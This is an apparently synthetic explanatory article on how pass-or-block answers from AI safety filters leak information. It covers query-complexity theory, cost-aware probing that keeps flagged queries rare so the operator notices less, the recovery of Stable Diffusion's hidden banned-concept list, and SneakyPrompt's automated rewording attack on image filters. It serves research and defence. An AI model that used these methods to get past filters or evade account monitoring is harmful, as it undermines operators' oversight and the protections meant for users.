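# Safety Filter Block Decisions as Feedback for Adversarial Probing

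## What a block reveals to the person who sent the query

Companies that run AI chatbots and image generators usually put a safety filter around the generating model. This separate component checks a request or an output and passes or blocks it, to stop material such as malware, sexual images of real people or help with biological weapons. The person who sent a request can normally tell whether it went through, so each block decision, whether pass or block, reveals a little about the filter. Adversarial probing means collecting this information deliberately by sending many requests, noting which ones the filter blocks, and using the pattern to choose what to send next.

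### Where the filter sits

A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model, the text the model writes, or the finished image, and some products run several of these checks in a row. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an image generator in which a language model checks each request, then a monitor examines all text and images going into the generator, and the same monitor examines the finished picture before the user gets it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar arrangement for text on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, where classifiers run on both the prompt and the text the model returns.

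A filter block differs from a refusal by the model itself. Developers train models to decline some requests, and these refusals are ordinary generated text, so their wording can change from one attempt to the next. A filter does not change the model. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's Gemini text models, describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and the model gets no feedback when one blocks a response.

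The person who sent a query can't always tell whether a classifier blocked it or the model refused it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, written for developers who use its Claude models, distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, which arrive as standard text. But Anthropic's billing guide for one of those models notes that both can carry the same "refusal" label, and that a separate category field shows which classifier acted. Someone who mistakes a model's refusal for a block will wrongly attribute the model's behavior to the classifier.

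### Scores, thresholds and the boundary

Most filters of this kind are classifiers. Write *x* for the thing under inspection, a prompt or a picture. The filter computes a score *s(x)*, which rises with the estimated chance that *x* breaks the rules, and compares it with a threshold *t*:

block *x* if *s(x)* > *t*, otherwise pass it.

The decision boundary separates the inputs the filter passes from those it blocks. Here it is the set of inputs where *s(x)* = *t*. Lowering *t* blocks more harmful material but also more harmless material.

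Gemini's filters show the model at work. They give each response a probability score between 0 and 1 in four harm categories, and the developer sets how high a score must be before the filter acts. In a sample blocked response that Google prints, the score for dangerous content is about 0.95 and the scores for hate speech, harassment and sexual content lie between 0.11 and 0.23. Only the dangerous-content score triggers the block. With several categories the filter blocks when any score *s<sub>k</sub>(x)* exceeds its own threshold *t<sub>k</sub>*, which is the same as saying that the largest of the differences *s<sub>k</sub>(x)* − *t<sub>k</sub>* is above zero. So there is still one boundary, though it has pieces that belong to different rules. (Google's default method for developers is a little more complicated, since it also uses a second score for severity.)

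A block does not establish whether a query is harmful. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) define a flagged query as one that the classifier labels as bad, whatever it really contains. Their example is a photograph of a puppy, which a filter can flag by mistake. Under the same definition, a harmful picture that the filter misses is not flagged.

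People outside the company usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the system's code, weights or internal scores. They can still use the filter as an oracle, a system whose answers to their queries reveal information it does not state directly. The information they get depends on the form of the answer. Hard-label feedback gives only the decision, one bit per query, while score feedback also gives the filter's numerical confidence.

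A hard label doesn't show how close a request came to passing the filter. If a prober changes a blocked request and the filter blocks the new version too, the two results look identical. With scores, the prober might see a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 and know that the change brought the request closer to passing.

With output filters, the sender doesn't choose *x*. The sender writes a prompt, the model generates an output from it, and the filter scores that output. The same prompt can therefore fail once and succeed a minute later. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the documentation for one of its image generators, includes a request for four images in which the filter removed two. This gives the sender an estimate of how often the prompt is blocked, though a very rough one from only four images.

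### The forms a block takes

Operators report blocks in several ways, and some of them give away much more than one bit.

- An error message can take the place of the answer. Azure OpenAI returns an error when a prompt trips the filter, and Microsoft's advice is "Modify the prompt and try again." Imagen's error text also suggests rephrasing, and it can include a numeric code. Google publishes the list that matches codes to categories such as violence or hate, and nearly every code applies either to prompts or to images, so the code usually shows which check caught the request too.
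- The picture may be blank or missing. Early users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own machines, sometimes got a plain black image, which Boykis (2022) traced to its safety filter. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a variant of that generator, describes a true-or-false flag for each image, which is hard-label feedback in its purest form. Imagen by default just leaves blocked pictures out of the set.
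- A stock refusal may arrive as if it were a normal reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response that names a policy area, for instance cyber or biological harm, with a sentence of explanation. In the chat product the user gets a notice that a different Claude model has taken over, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.
- An answer can stop partway. When Azure OpenAI sends text in segments as the model writes it, the segments stop once the filter detects a violation, and the last one carries a marker for filtering. The sender keeps what came before, and so has some idea of where in the answer the trouble began.
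- The account itself can feel the effect. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs more checks, and in high-confidence cases it blocks an individual user's identifier from later requests to its GPT-5 model. In guidance on cybersecurity requests, OpenAI says that it may temporarily revoke access after human review and warnings.

The last of these is the hardest for a sender to interpret. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. It adds that many recent requests that look risky can lead to temporary checks on everything the account sends, including requests on unrelated subjects. A slow answer may therefore reflect the sender's activity over the last few days rather than the current request.

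Penalizing accounts for flagged queries also makes it harder for a prober to learn about the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues write the prober's cost as *Q*<sub>total</sub> · *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> · *c*<sub>flagged</sub>, where the two *Q* terms count all queries and flagged queries, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the small cost of sending any query, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of a flag, such as a suspended account. They assume *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is far larger than *c*<sub>0</sub>. So the query budget, the number of queries a prober can make before running out of money, time or accounts, depends heavily on how many of the queries are flagged.

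Some filters return more than a single bit but less than a full score. Microsoft can return a severity label for each harm category along with the answer, even when it filters nothing. Each label has four possible levels (safe, low, medium, high), so it carries at most two bits. A score from 0 to 1 rounded to one decimal place has eleven possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits. The prober learns less when the result is predictable. For example, a prober who is already 99% sure that the filter will block a query learns less than a tenth of a bit on average from finding out whether it does.

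Google's practice is inconsistent. Its Gemini documentation says that scores are rounded to one decimal place, but the sample response on the same page shows eight digits. For Imagen, Google rounds the scores, returns none for a blocked image, and withholds the scores of some sensitive internal filters. Google still offers detailed ratings. *Understand and configure safety settings* lists Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, among the models that support them.

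A pass can also mislead the sender. OpenAI tested its newest image system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With the larger of the two models tested, 21.9% of the prompts ended in a block, 77.0% in a safe picture and 1.09% in a violating picture that would have reached the user. Most senders would therefore have seen no block but still not received the forbidden image. These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the test set is adversarial. Prompts for sexual content were blocked 89.1% of the time and political ones 9.2%, so a sender would learn much more from block decisions about the rule on sexual content than about the rule on political content.

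### A filter that blocks cats

An image-sharing site might have a filter that blocks photographs of cats. The site has not published the rule, and the sender sees only "blocked" or "posted". The filter always gives the same result for the same picture.

If a sender uploads a photograph of a tabby on a green sofa and the filter blocks it, the sender learns from that one decision that this picture is blocked, but almost nothing about why. The cause could be the cat, the sofa, the colour green or something in the corner of the room.

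The sender then submits a picture of the same sofa without the cat, and the filter passes it. The sender learns much more from the two decisions together than from either alone. The filter's boundary lies somewhere between two pictures that differ only in the cat, so the cat is the likely cause of the block. The sender doesn't yet know whether the rule covers cats, pets, animals or fur.

Eight more photographs bring the total to ten:

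| Photograph | Answer |
|---|---|
| A dog on the sofa | Passed |
| A cat in a garden | Blocked |
| A lynx in snow | Blocked |
| A lion at a zoo | Passed |
| A pencil drawing of a cat | Passed |
| A bronze statue of a cat | Passed |
| A fur hat on the sofa | Blocked |
| A cat under a blanket, ears and tail showing | Passed |

The sender now knows that the sofa is irrelevant and dogs are allowed, and the rule seems to concern living cats and animals that look like them. The filter wrongly blocked the fur hat and missed the cat under the blanket, so it reacts to appearance and makes both false positives and false negatives. The sender still doesn't know *s* or *t*. The fur hat's score may be just over the threshold or far above it, and only score feedback would show which. Ten yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible rules, and there are far more conceivable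 rules about photographs. The sender gets as far as "cats" by starting with sensible guesses about what a site might want to ban.

The cause of a block is harder to identify in real systems. Anthropic points out that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

### Three aims

The ten photographs would serve three kinds of prober differently.

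Someone who only wants to get a cat picture onto the site can stop once the tenth upload passes. They need one input that passes and don't need to understand why it did. Abusers mostly want this, and so do the testers companies hire to find such inputs first. The testers report what they find, though, and may have the operator's permission to ignore account limits.

Copying the filter takes far more than ten labelled photographs. The prober uses the filter's answers as training data for a surrogate, a model that imitates the filter. The prober can then test inputs on the surrogate in private, without being flagged or losing an account, though an input that passes the surrogate may still fail against the original. Academic researchers build surrogates to measure how much information a filter reveals, and abusers can use them to prepare an attack.

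The remaining aim is to learn what the operator has decided to ban and whether the filter applies that policy evenly. The lynx and the fur hat are the most informative uploads in the set for this purpose. Academic auditors ask such questions when a company publishes vague rules or none. They may ask, for example, whether a filter treats the same sentence differently when it names a different group. People who live under censorship need to know which subjects will get their posts removed or their accounts closed. They may also share the first aim, getting a message past the filter, which in their case is not obviously abuse.

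Ordinary customers do the same thing without any such purpose. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, a post on Google's developer forum, ApsidD described a prompt about two presidents meeting that returned no image and no reason, while a prompt for one president worked. The developer concluded that the first prompt broke some rule, using the same reasoning as in the example of the sofa with and without the cat. The conclusion was shaky, since the first prompt worked on another Google site.

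### Why operators report blocks at all

An operator who wanted to leak nothing would give no sign of a block, and there are ways to blur or hide the outcome. But filters make mistakes, and the people affected need to know. A developer's post on Microsoft's support forum, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, describes a French instruction to ask users whether they prefer the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter labelled it as sexual content of medium severity. Without the label, the developer would not have known what to complain about. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, mkcoder reports a block on a portrait of a man called John Smith, with a code that Google's list assigns to celebrities. The code suggests that the filter mistook an ordinary name for a famous one.

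Missing explanations also cause practical problems. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for six images and received only a statement that the safety system had rejected the request. The developer added that in other cases some images are missing with no reason given. Developers who depend on the service then have to guess whether a filter blocked the images or something broke.

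Every detail that helps these developers helps a prober as much. Naming a category narrows down which rule to work around, and suggesting a rephrase invites another query. Operators also want to hear about wrong blocks. Anthropic admits to false positives, asks users to report them, and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. Users can only send those reports if they know they were blocked.

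Anthropic gives probers and honest users the same notice but tries to treat them differently through billing. It charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, and says it does so to disrupt attempts at large-scale circumvention. The charge applies to three categories (biology, help with building competing models, and extraction of the model's reasoning) in which the company measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for blocks in its cyber category at that stage, and it warns that harmless security work can trigger them. Anthropic therefore charges probers only where its filter is already accurate. Where a filter often errs, the operator can't charge for blocks without also charging many honest users, and those users most need a clear notice.

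## How many pass-or-block answers it takes

The more predictable a block decision is, the less a prober learns from it. Information theory measures this in bits, which gives a minimum number of queries that any prober needs. The minimum is often very low, and whether a real prober gets close to it depends on the shape of the filter's boundary and on how heavily the operator penalizes blocked queries.

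### The information in one answer

Suppose a prober thinks the filter will block a certain query with probability *p*. An outcome that had probability *q* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. Weighting the two possible outcomes by how often they happen gives the average information in the answer, known as its entropy:

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

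When a filter blocks a query with probability *p*, its answer gives an average of exactly one bit of information at *p* = 0.5, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. The average falls to 0.47 bits at *p* = 0.1 and to about 0.011 bits at *p* = 0.001. The value is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a filter that blocks 999 queries in a thousand gives as little information per answer as one that blocks one in a thousand.

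The probability is the prober's estimate of how the filter will respond, not a property of the filter. Someone who has never probed the cat filter and thinks a pass and a block equally likely learns one bit from uploading a tabby, while someone who has already worked out the rule learns nothing from the same upload.

A filter that blocks nearly every attempt gives a prober almost no guidance. If one in a thousand variations on a forbidden request would pass, each block gives about 0.0014 bits of information. The first pass gives almost 10 bits, but it takes 1,000 attempts on average to get there, and until then every answer is the same, so the prober can't tell which variations are closer to passing.

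If a row of inputs runs from harmless to plainly forbidden, the filter's boundary lies at one of *N* places along it. The prober's *k* pass-or-block answers can form at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences. To tell the places apart, the prober needs a different sequence for each, so 2<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least *N*. The minimum number of answers is therefore log<sub>2</sub> *N*, rounded up, which is 10 for a thousand places and 20 for a million. Binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining stretch each time, achieves this minimum.

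Binary search works only because the row has an order, though. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the paper that began the theory of evading classifiers by querying them, describes a case with no such order. Each input has *n* yes-or-no features, and the filter passes exactly two inputs. The prober knows one and wants the other, which would serve them better. With 20 features the counting minimum is 20 answers, but no query divides the remaining candidates in half, so the prober has to guess among about a million combinations.

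The minimum number of queries rises in inverse proportion when each answer carries less than one bit. If a secret has *K* possible values, each answer leaks *I* bits on average and the prober accepts an error rate of ε, then the prober needs at least ((1 − ε) log<sub>2</sub> *K* − 1)/*I* queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested this relation on seven language models, with attacks that extracted hidden instructions, drew out harmful answers or recovered text the model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacker always saw the model's reply, and in some settings also saw the numerical scores behind each word or the model's written reasoning. When the attack adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. These attacks took about a thousand queries with the reply alone, about a hundred with scores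 added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed instruction, without using the replies, didn't follow the relation.

Those counts don't apply to safety filters, because a chat model's reply contains far more than a pass or a block. The simpler formula that Kaneko and Baldwin propose as a general minimum, log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε)/*I*, can also be too high. If a single answer fully reveals a yes-or-no secret, one query is enough, but the formula gives seven at a 1% error rate. The measured relation between leakage and queries doesn't depend on that formula.

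A filter's user is also worse placed than someone who can choose the threshold. In Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, the observer picks a threshold and learns only whether a hidden score exceeds it. Repeated queries on one input would recover the score by binary search, and seven answers would fix it to within 0.01. The sender of a request to a safety filter normally can't move the threshold, only the request, and a fixed filter gives the same request the same answer every time. (Developers who set Gemini's thresholds have some of that power, but they see the scores anyway.)

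Plaud and colleagues then limit themselves to one query per input. They can still estimate how reliable the hidden scores are overall, though more slowly than if they could see them. Cutting their error bound tenfold takes about 316 times as many inputs, compared with about 32 times as many when the scores are visible.

### One passing input is cheaper than the whole boundary

In the problem Lowd and Meek study, a filter blocks a spammer's ideal message. Each change to the message makes it a slightly worse advertisement, so the spammer wants the best advertisement the filter will pass. The spammer starts with one message the filter blocks and one it passes, and can test any other. The spammer isn't trying to learn the rest of the filter.

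The filters are linear classifiers, which were common in spam filtering at the time. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features it finds and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary is flat. For features that vary continuously, Lowd and Meek prove that a prober can come as close as they like to the smallest change that gets a message through, where changes to each feature are weighted by how much the prober wants to avoid them. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. The proof depends on the flat boundary, because a prober who measures a feature's effect on the score near one point of the boundary knows it for the whole boundary. The smallest change then involves only one feature, the one that moves the score most per unit of weighted change.

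Some features, such as whether a word is present, can only be yes or no. For these, Lowd and Meek prove that working out whether a given feature can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time. A prober may therefore be unable to learn even this simple filter completely. But if all changes to a message count equally, the prober can always find a passing message that needs at most twice as many changes as the minimum, again with polynomially many queries.

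They also simulated the attack against two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. The simulated spammer saw only whether a message got through, and could add or remove words from a list of either 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. The median disguise needed between 10 and 34 word changes, and more than half of the disguises used within 17% of the fewest changes possible. These figures exclude the runs (16% against one filter, 28% against the other) in which the spammer never found two messages that differed in one feature and got different answers.

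Lowd and Meek gave their spammer no query limit and no penalty for blocks, and they designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries. But an operator would almost certainly have noticed the spammer sending thousands of variants of one message to a test account.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the theory to curved boundaries. Its results cover every filter for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. This includes linear classifiers and detectors that pass anything close enough to normal traffic and block the rest.

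Suppose a filter has *D* features and a convex blocked set, and a disguise is measured by the sum of its changes to each feature. Let *L* be the number of halving steps needed to narrow the smallest sum that passes from a rough starting range to the precision the prober wants. Nelson and colleagues' basic search needs at most 2·*D*·*L* queries, and they prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than the larger of *D* and *L*. If the starting range spans a factor of 1,000 and the prober wants to be within 10% of the smallest sum, *L* is 7, so a filter with 1,000 features would take between 1,000 and 14,000 queries in the worst case. When the passing set is convex instead, the count grows roughly as *D*<sup>5</sup>, which is still polynomial but comes to about 10<sup>15</sup> queries for 1,000 features, too many for anyone to send.

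An attacker can get a message past the filter without mapping its whole boundary. At any point, many different filters would fit the answers received. Copying the filter requires asking until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere, but an attacker who wants to get one message through can stop once all the candidates would pass the same message and it is close to the one the attacker wants to send, even if they disagree elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues cite an earlier proof that learning a convex set in general takes a number of queries exponential in *D*, but their own search doesn't need that many.

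If the prober measures a disguise by straight-line distance instead of a sum of changes, the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Their formula implies that, with 100 features, finding a disguise within 10% of the minimum distance can take more than 10<sup>37</sup> queries, and finding one within a factor of two can take about 1.3 million. If just over ten times the minimum is good enough, the basic search with its 2·*D*·*L* queries works again. The large query counts therefore protect a filter against near-perfect disguises, but many abusers would settle for worse ones.

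A prober can even ignore the geometry altogether. If a share *q* of their attempts would pass, random trying succeeds after 1/*q* attempts on average, whatever shape the boundary has. At the 1.09% success rate in OpenAI's image test, that would be about 92 prompts if each were an independent draw. (The odds certainly differ between prompts, so a real prober might do much better or much worse.)

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a more irregular boundary raises the number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the classifier learns, but not the examples it learned from, and tries to disguise at least half of the inputs that someone with full knowledge could disguise. If any one plan of attack would work against at most a share *s* of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker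 needs about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*) answers to pick the right plan. This is the counting argument again, and it gives only about 20 answers when *s* is one in a million.

For some classifiers *s* is far smaller than that. Głuch and Urbanke analyse a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of its closest training example, on artificial data spread along two parallel lines. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples and an answer about one stretch reveals little about the others. They suggest that linear classifiers, and perhaps neural networks, are much less secure by this measure. I wouldn't rely on the nearest-neighbour result for safety filters, since a prober who needs only one passing input can work on one stretch and ignore the rest.

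### When a block costs more than a pass

The counts so far treat all queries alike, but the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues assigns *c*<sub>0</sub> to every query and adds *c*<sub>flagged</sub> for each block. When blocks make up most of the cost, what matters to the prober is the information gained per block, *h*(*p*)/*p*. This is two bits at *p* = 0.5, about eight bits at *p* = 0.01, and less than a tenth of a bit at *p* = 0.99, so the prober should send queries that will probably pass. Earlier attacks did not do this, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that half or more of those attacks' queries were flagged.

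They use the egg-dropping puzzle to show what a more careful prober could do. The task is to find the highest floor of an *N*-floor building from which an egg survives a fall, using only a few eggs. A surviving egg corresponds to a pass and a broken egg to a block.

With 100 floors and one egg, the only safe method is to start at the first floor and go up one at a time, which can take 100 drops. If the egg breaks after skipping a floor, there is no way to tell which of two floors is the lowest that breaks it. With two eggs, the first can take large steps and the second can check the floors in between. Steps of ten floors need at most 19 drops. It's better to start at floor 14 and shorten each step by one, to 27, then 39, then 50 and so on. Each extra drop of the first egg then leaves one fewer floor for the second to check, so the total never exceeds 14.

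*d* drops and *k* eggs are enough for up to C(*d*,1) + C(*d*,2) + … + C(*d*,*k*) floors, where C(*d*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *d*. With two eggs, 13 drops cover 91 floors and 14 cover 105. The last two columns of the table give the worst-case total when an ordinary query counts as 1 and a block counts as 10 or 1,000.

| Blocks allowed | Queries, worst case | Cost if a block costs 10 | Cost if a block costs 1,000 |
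|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 2,014 |
| 3 | 9 | 39 | 3,009 |
| 7 | 7 | 77 | 7,007 |

Binary search takes seven queries, the minimum, and a search allowed only five blocks can match it. Allowing two blocks instead of one saves 86 queries, so the one-block search is the best choice when avoiding a block matters more than those 86 queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues think real platforms are well past that point. They looked at the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users put 1,000 photos in one album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From this they estimate that an attacker should weigh a block 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as a pass. This is an educated guess based on two social networks, and the ratio would be different for a chatbot company that bans accounts faster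 or hardly at all.

A heavy penalty for each block therefore changes the prober's behaviour as well as the total penalty. The one-block search sends up to 99 queries that pass and one that is blocked, so an operator who counts only flagged queries would see a single violation. The evidence of probing would be in the queries that pass, a long run of nearly identical inputs that move gradually toward the boundary.

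The trick works only when the prober already has a line of inputs to move along. Attackers probing image classifiers also need to find which direction to move in, and many do this by making small random changes at the boundary and seeing which ones pass. About half of those queries are flagged, so they yield only about two bits per block. Debenedetti and colleagues see no easy way to improve on this, because choosing changes that will pass requires knowing the shape of the boundary, which is what the prober is trying to learn.

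### Where language breaks the assumptions

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, assume a fixed filter that has a simple boundary and returns its true decision for every query. They also assume the prober knows which features the filter uses and can test any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions favor the prober. A real prober may see only some of the answers, or noisy ones, and may know only part of the feature set. Each query must also be a real object, such as an email, and it is generally hard to find one with the desired features. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what a prober learns about a filter is still useful after the operator retrains it.

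Text makes most of these problems worse. Two sentences have no halfway point between them, so a prober can't test the middle. Changing one word can turn a block into a pass, and changing another can turn it back, so requests ordered by apparent harm may cross the boundary many times. Binary search then finds one crossing and misses the rest. There is also no reason to expect a filter that reads a whole request in context to have a flat or convex boundary.

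The drawbacks of disguising a request can't simply be added together either. A change that gets a request past the filter may also stop the generating model from understanding it, or produce an answer that is no use to the sender. Spam succeeded once it was delivered, but a chatbot request must still get a useful answer after it passes the filter.

Accurate and stable answers are also less common, because output filters, model refusals and account-level checks make block decisions harder to interpret. This noise reduces the information in each answer, but an answer that is wrong at random one time in ten still carries up to 0.53 bits.

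These failures weaken the attacker's and the defender's guarantees equally. No theorem shows that a prober will get a harmful request past a language filter within 14,000 queries. The exponential results describe the worst filter in a family and a nearly perfect disguise, so they have little bearing on a particular product. The counting minimum still holds because it doesn't depend on geometry, but a minimum of 20 answers is too low to be of much use to either side. Experiments are needed to find how many queries a real filter withstands.

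### What a defender can change

The same arithmetic shows what an operator has to work with: the information in each answer, the number of answers one person can get, and the price of a block. A prober with a budget *M* who sends queries with block probability *p* can afford *M*/(*c*<sub>0</sub> + *p*·*c*<sub>flagged</sub>) of them on average. The most they can learn is

*M* · *h*(*p*) / (*c*<sub>0</sub> + *p* · *c*<sub>flagged</sub>) bits.

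Suppose a prober has 10,000 points to spend, and a query uses 1 point if it passes and 1,000 if it is blocked. A prober whose queries each have a 50% chance of being blocked can send about 20 of them and learns 20 bits. With a 0.5% chance of a block, the prober can send about 1,670 queries and learns up to 76 bits. Few real probers could choose their queries that well, so 76 bits is a ceiling.

Making the penalty for each block ten times as large lowers that ceiling from 76 bits to about 10. A cap of 500 answers alone has much less effect, because the careful prober would switch to riskier queries, with a block probability of about 1.9%, and could still learn up to 68 bits. The cap has to be much lower to limit the prober substantially. It also has to apply to each person across all their accounts, since someone with ten accounts would otherwise have ten times the allowance.

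Halving the information in each answer halves the total that every prober gets, including one who almost never triggers a block. Honest users, such as the developer with the French instruction, also get less information. A heavier penalty for blocks affects the same developer, and a cap on requests affects any customer who sends many ordinary ones.

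## Laboratory tests on image-generation filters

Experiments on image generators give the first figures for how many queries it takes to get past a real filter. In the earliest, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) hardly needed queries because they worked out the filter's rules from its published code. A year later, another group attacked several filters by sending prompts and using the results as feedback. Both studies tested systems that are now old.

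### Reading a filter from its code

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with a filter that had almost no documentation. The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training places a picture and a fitting caption close together. When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, the filter computes the picture's embedding *v*, a list of 768 numbers, and compares it with 17 stored embeddings *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>17</sub>, each standing for a banned concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter replaces the picture with a black one if, for any *k*,

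cos(*v*, *c<sub>k</sub>*) > *t<sub>k</sub>* − *a*.

The thresholds *t<sub>k</sub>* lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment *a* is normally zero but rises to 0.01 when the picture is close to any of three "special care" concepts, all of which refer to children. Such a picture must be further from the 17 banned concepts to pass. Otherwise, this is the multi-category filter described earlier, with a single boundary made of 17 pieces.

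The developers published the code and the embeddings but not the words the embeddings represented. Rando and colleagues recovered these words with a method used to crack scrambled passwords. They ran lists of likely words through the same public version of CLIP and looked for embeddings that matched the published ones. This took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses at the other two.

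After publishing, the researchers learned that LAION, an organisation that releases open datasets, had the plain list on an unlinked web page. The list confirmed the 15 matches and showed that one of the two guesses, despite a similarity of 0.93 to the stored embedding, left out the concept's reference to a child.

The researchers recovered these rules from stored embeddings, not from block decisions. Picking one word out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, and a single embedding of 768 numbers supplies far more. A prober who saw only pass-or-block answers would need at least 13 of them for each concept, and in practice many more. The search also ran entirely on hardware the researchers controlled, so no operator could have noticed it.

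All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. This explained why the researchers had never seen the filter block violent or gory pictures, even violent pictures of children. The special-care rule doesn't help there, because it only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts. The filter was also unreliable on sexual content, and one such request got past it about half the time. Rando and colleagues attribute this to the filter's use of a single embedding to represent the whole picture. They suggest checking parts of a picture separately or adding a filter on the prompt.

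The filter also blocked harmless pictures. One prompt asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the 15 pictures that Stable Diffusion made from it. With Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman in his place, it blocked none. This part of the study did use block decisions, in the same way as the photographs of the sofa with and without the cat. Block decisions alone could not explain why the filter blocked the pictures, but the public code made it possible to see that CLIP had placed them close to the general concept for explicit material.

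With only fifteen pictures, the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The researchers also found the prompt by chance rather than by sampling ordinary requests, so the test doesn't measure the filter's overall error rate.

### The dispute over documenting filters

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should fully document their safety filters, including those in closed services such as OpenAI's DALL·E. They cite the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also note that developers who build applications on Stable Diffusion have no reason to add a filter for violence if they don't know that the existing one ignores it, and that outsiders can't tell whether an operator is using a hidden list for censorship. They want developers to keep a public record of known failures, as the software industry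 does for security holes, and to name someone who receives reports.

Stable Diffusion's developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had obscured the list to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid point but think the drawbacks of obscuring the list outweigh it. The developers' reason is unrelated to stopping attackers, and putting the list behind a content warning would have limited exposure just as well.

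The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks, however, because a filter has no equivalent of the secret key that allows a cipher's design to be public. An attacker who has the code, embeddings and thresholds can search for a passing input offline, without any of the flagged queries that Debenedetti and colleagues count on to slow probers down. Operators of hosted services therefore have good reason to withhold those details. Publishing the subjects a filter covers reveals much less, and Google already does something close to this with its public list of codes for blocked images.

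Stable Diffusion's technical details were already public, and an attacker could recover the hidden words with a minute of rented computing. Hiding them also left honest developers without a plain statement of what the filter covered. The argument for documentation seems clearly right in this case.

### SneakyPrompt

In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) describe their program as the first automated attack on the filters of image generators. The program repeatedly rewords a blocked prompt, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to guide later attempts with the results of earlier ones. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (*SneakyPrompt*, 2023) announced that the paper would be presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference.

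The attacker in this study could send prompts and see either the resulting picture or a sign that the filter had blocked it, such as a black image. The attacker also had a text encoder, a model like the text half of CLIP, on their own computer. They could send up to 60 queries for each forbidden prompt.

Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for explicit pictures. They ran the attack against Stable Diffusion with several filters, and against DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, through its paid interface. One of the filters blocked cats and dogs, which let them demonstrate the attack on 100 harmless prompts.

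In the table, "passing version found" is the share of searches that produced a prompt that passed the filter. "Passes again" is the share of later uses in which such a prompt passed again.

| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Passing version found | Average queries | Passes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 63% | 100% | 9.5 | 69% |
| List of forbidden words | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
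| Text classifier | 94% | 79% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.2 | 72% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 82% | 100% | 22.3 | 70% |
| Cat and dog classifier | 81% | 99% | 17.3 | 59% |
| DALL·E 2's hidden filter | 100% | 57% | 24.5 | 100% |

These counts are thousands of times lower than those of the simulated spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment. The spammer was looking for a nearly minimal disguise, while SneakyPrompt stops once it gets a picture similar enough to the one the attacker wants.

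The last column shows what happened when prompts were reused, which affects how much effort an attack takes. Prompts that had passed a text filter continued to pass, while those that had passed an image filter were often blocked later because each use produced a new picture. DALL·E 2 accepted every reused prompt, which suggests that its filter worked mainly on the text, though this is inferred without access to the filter itself.

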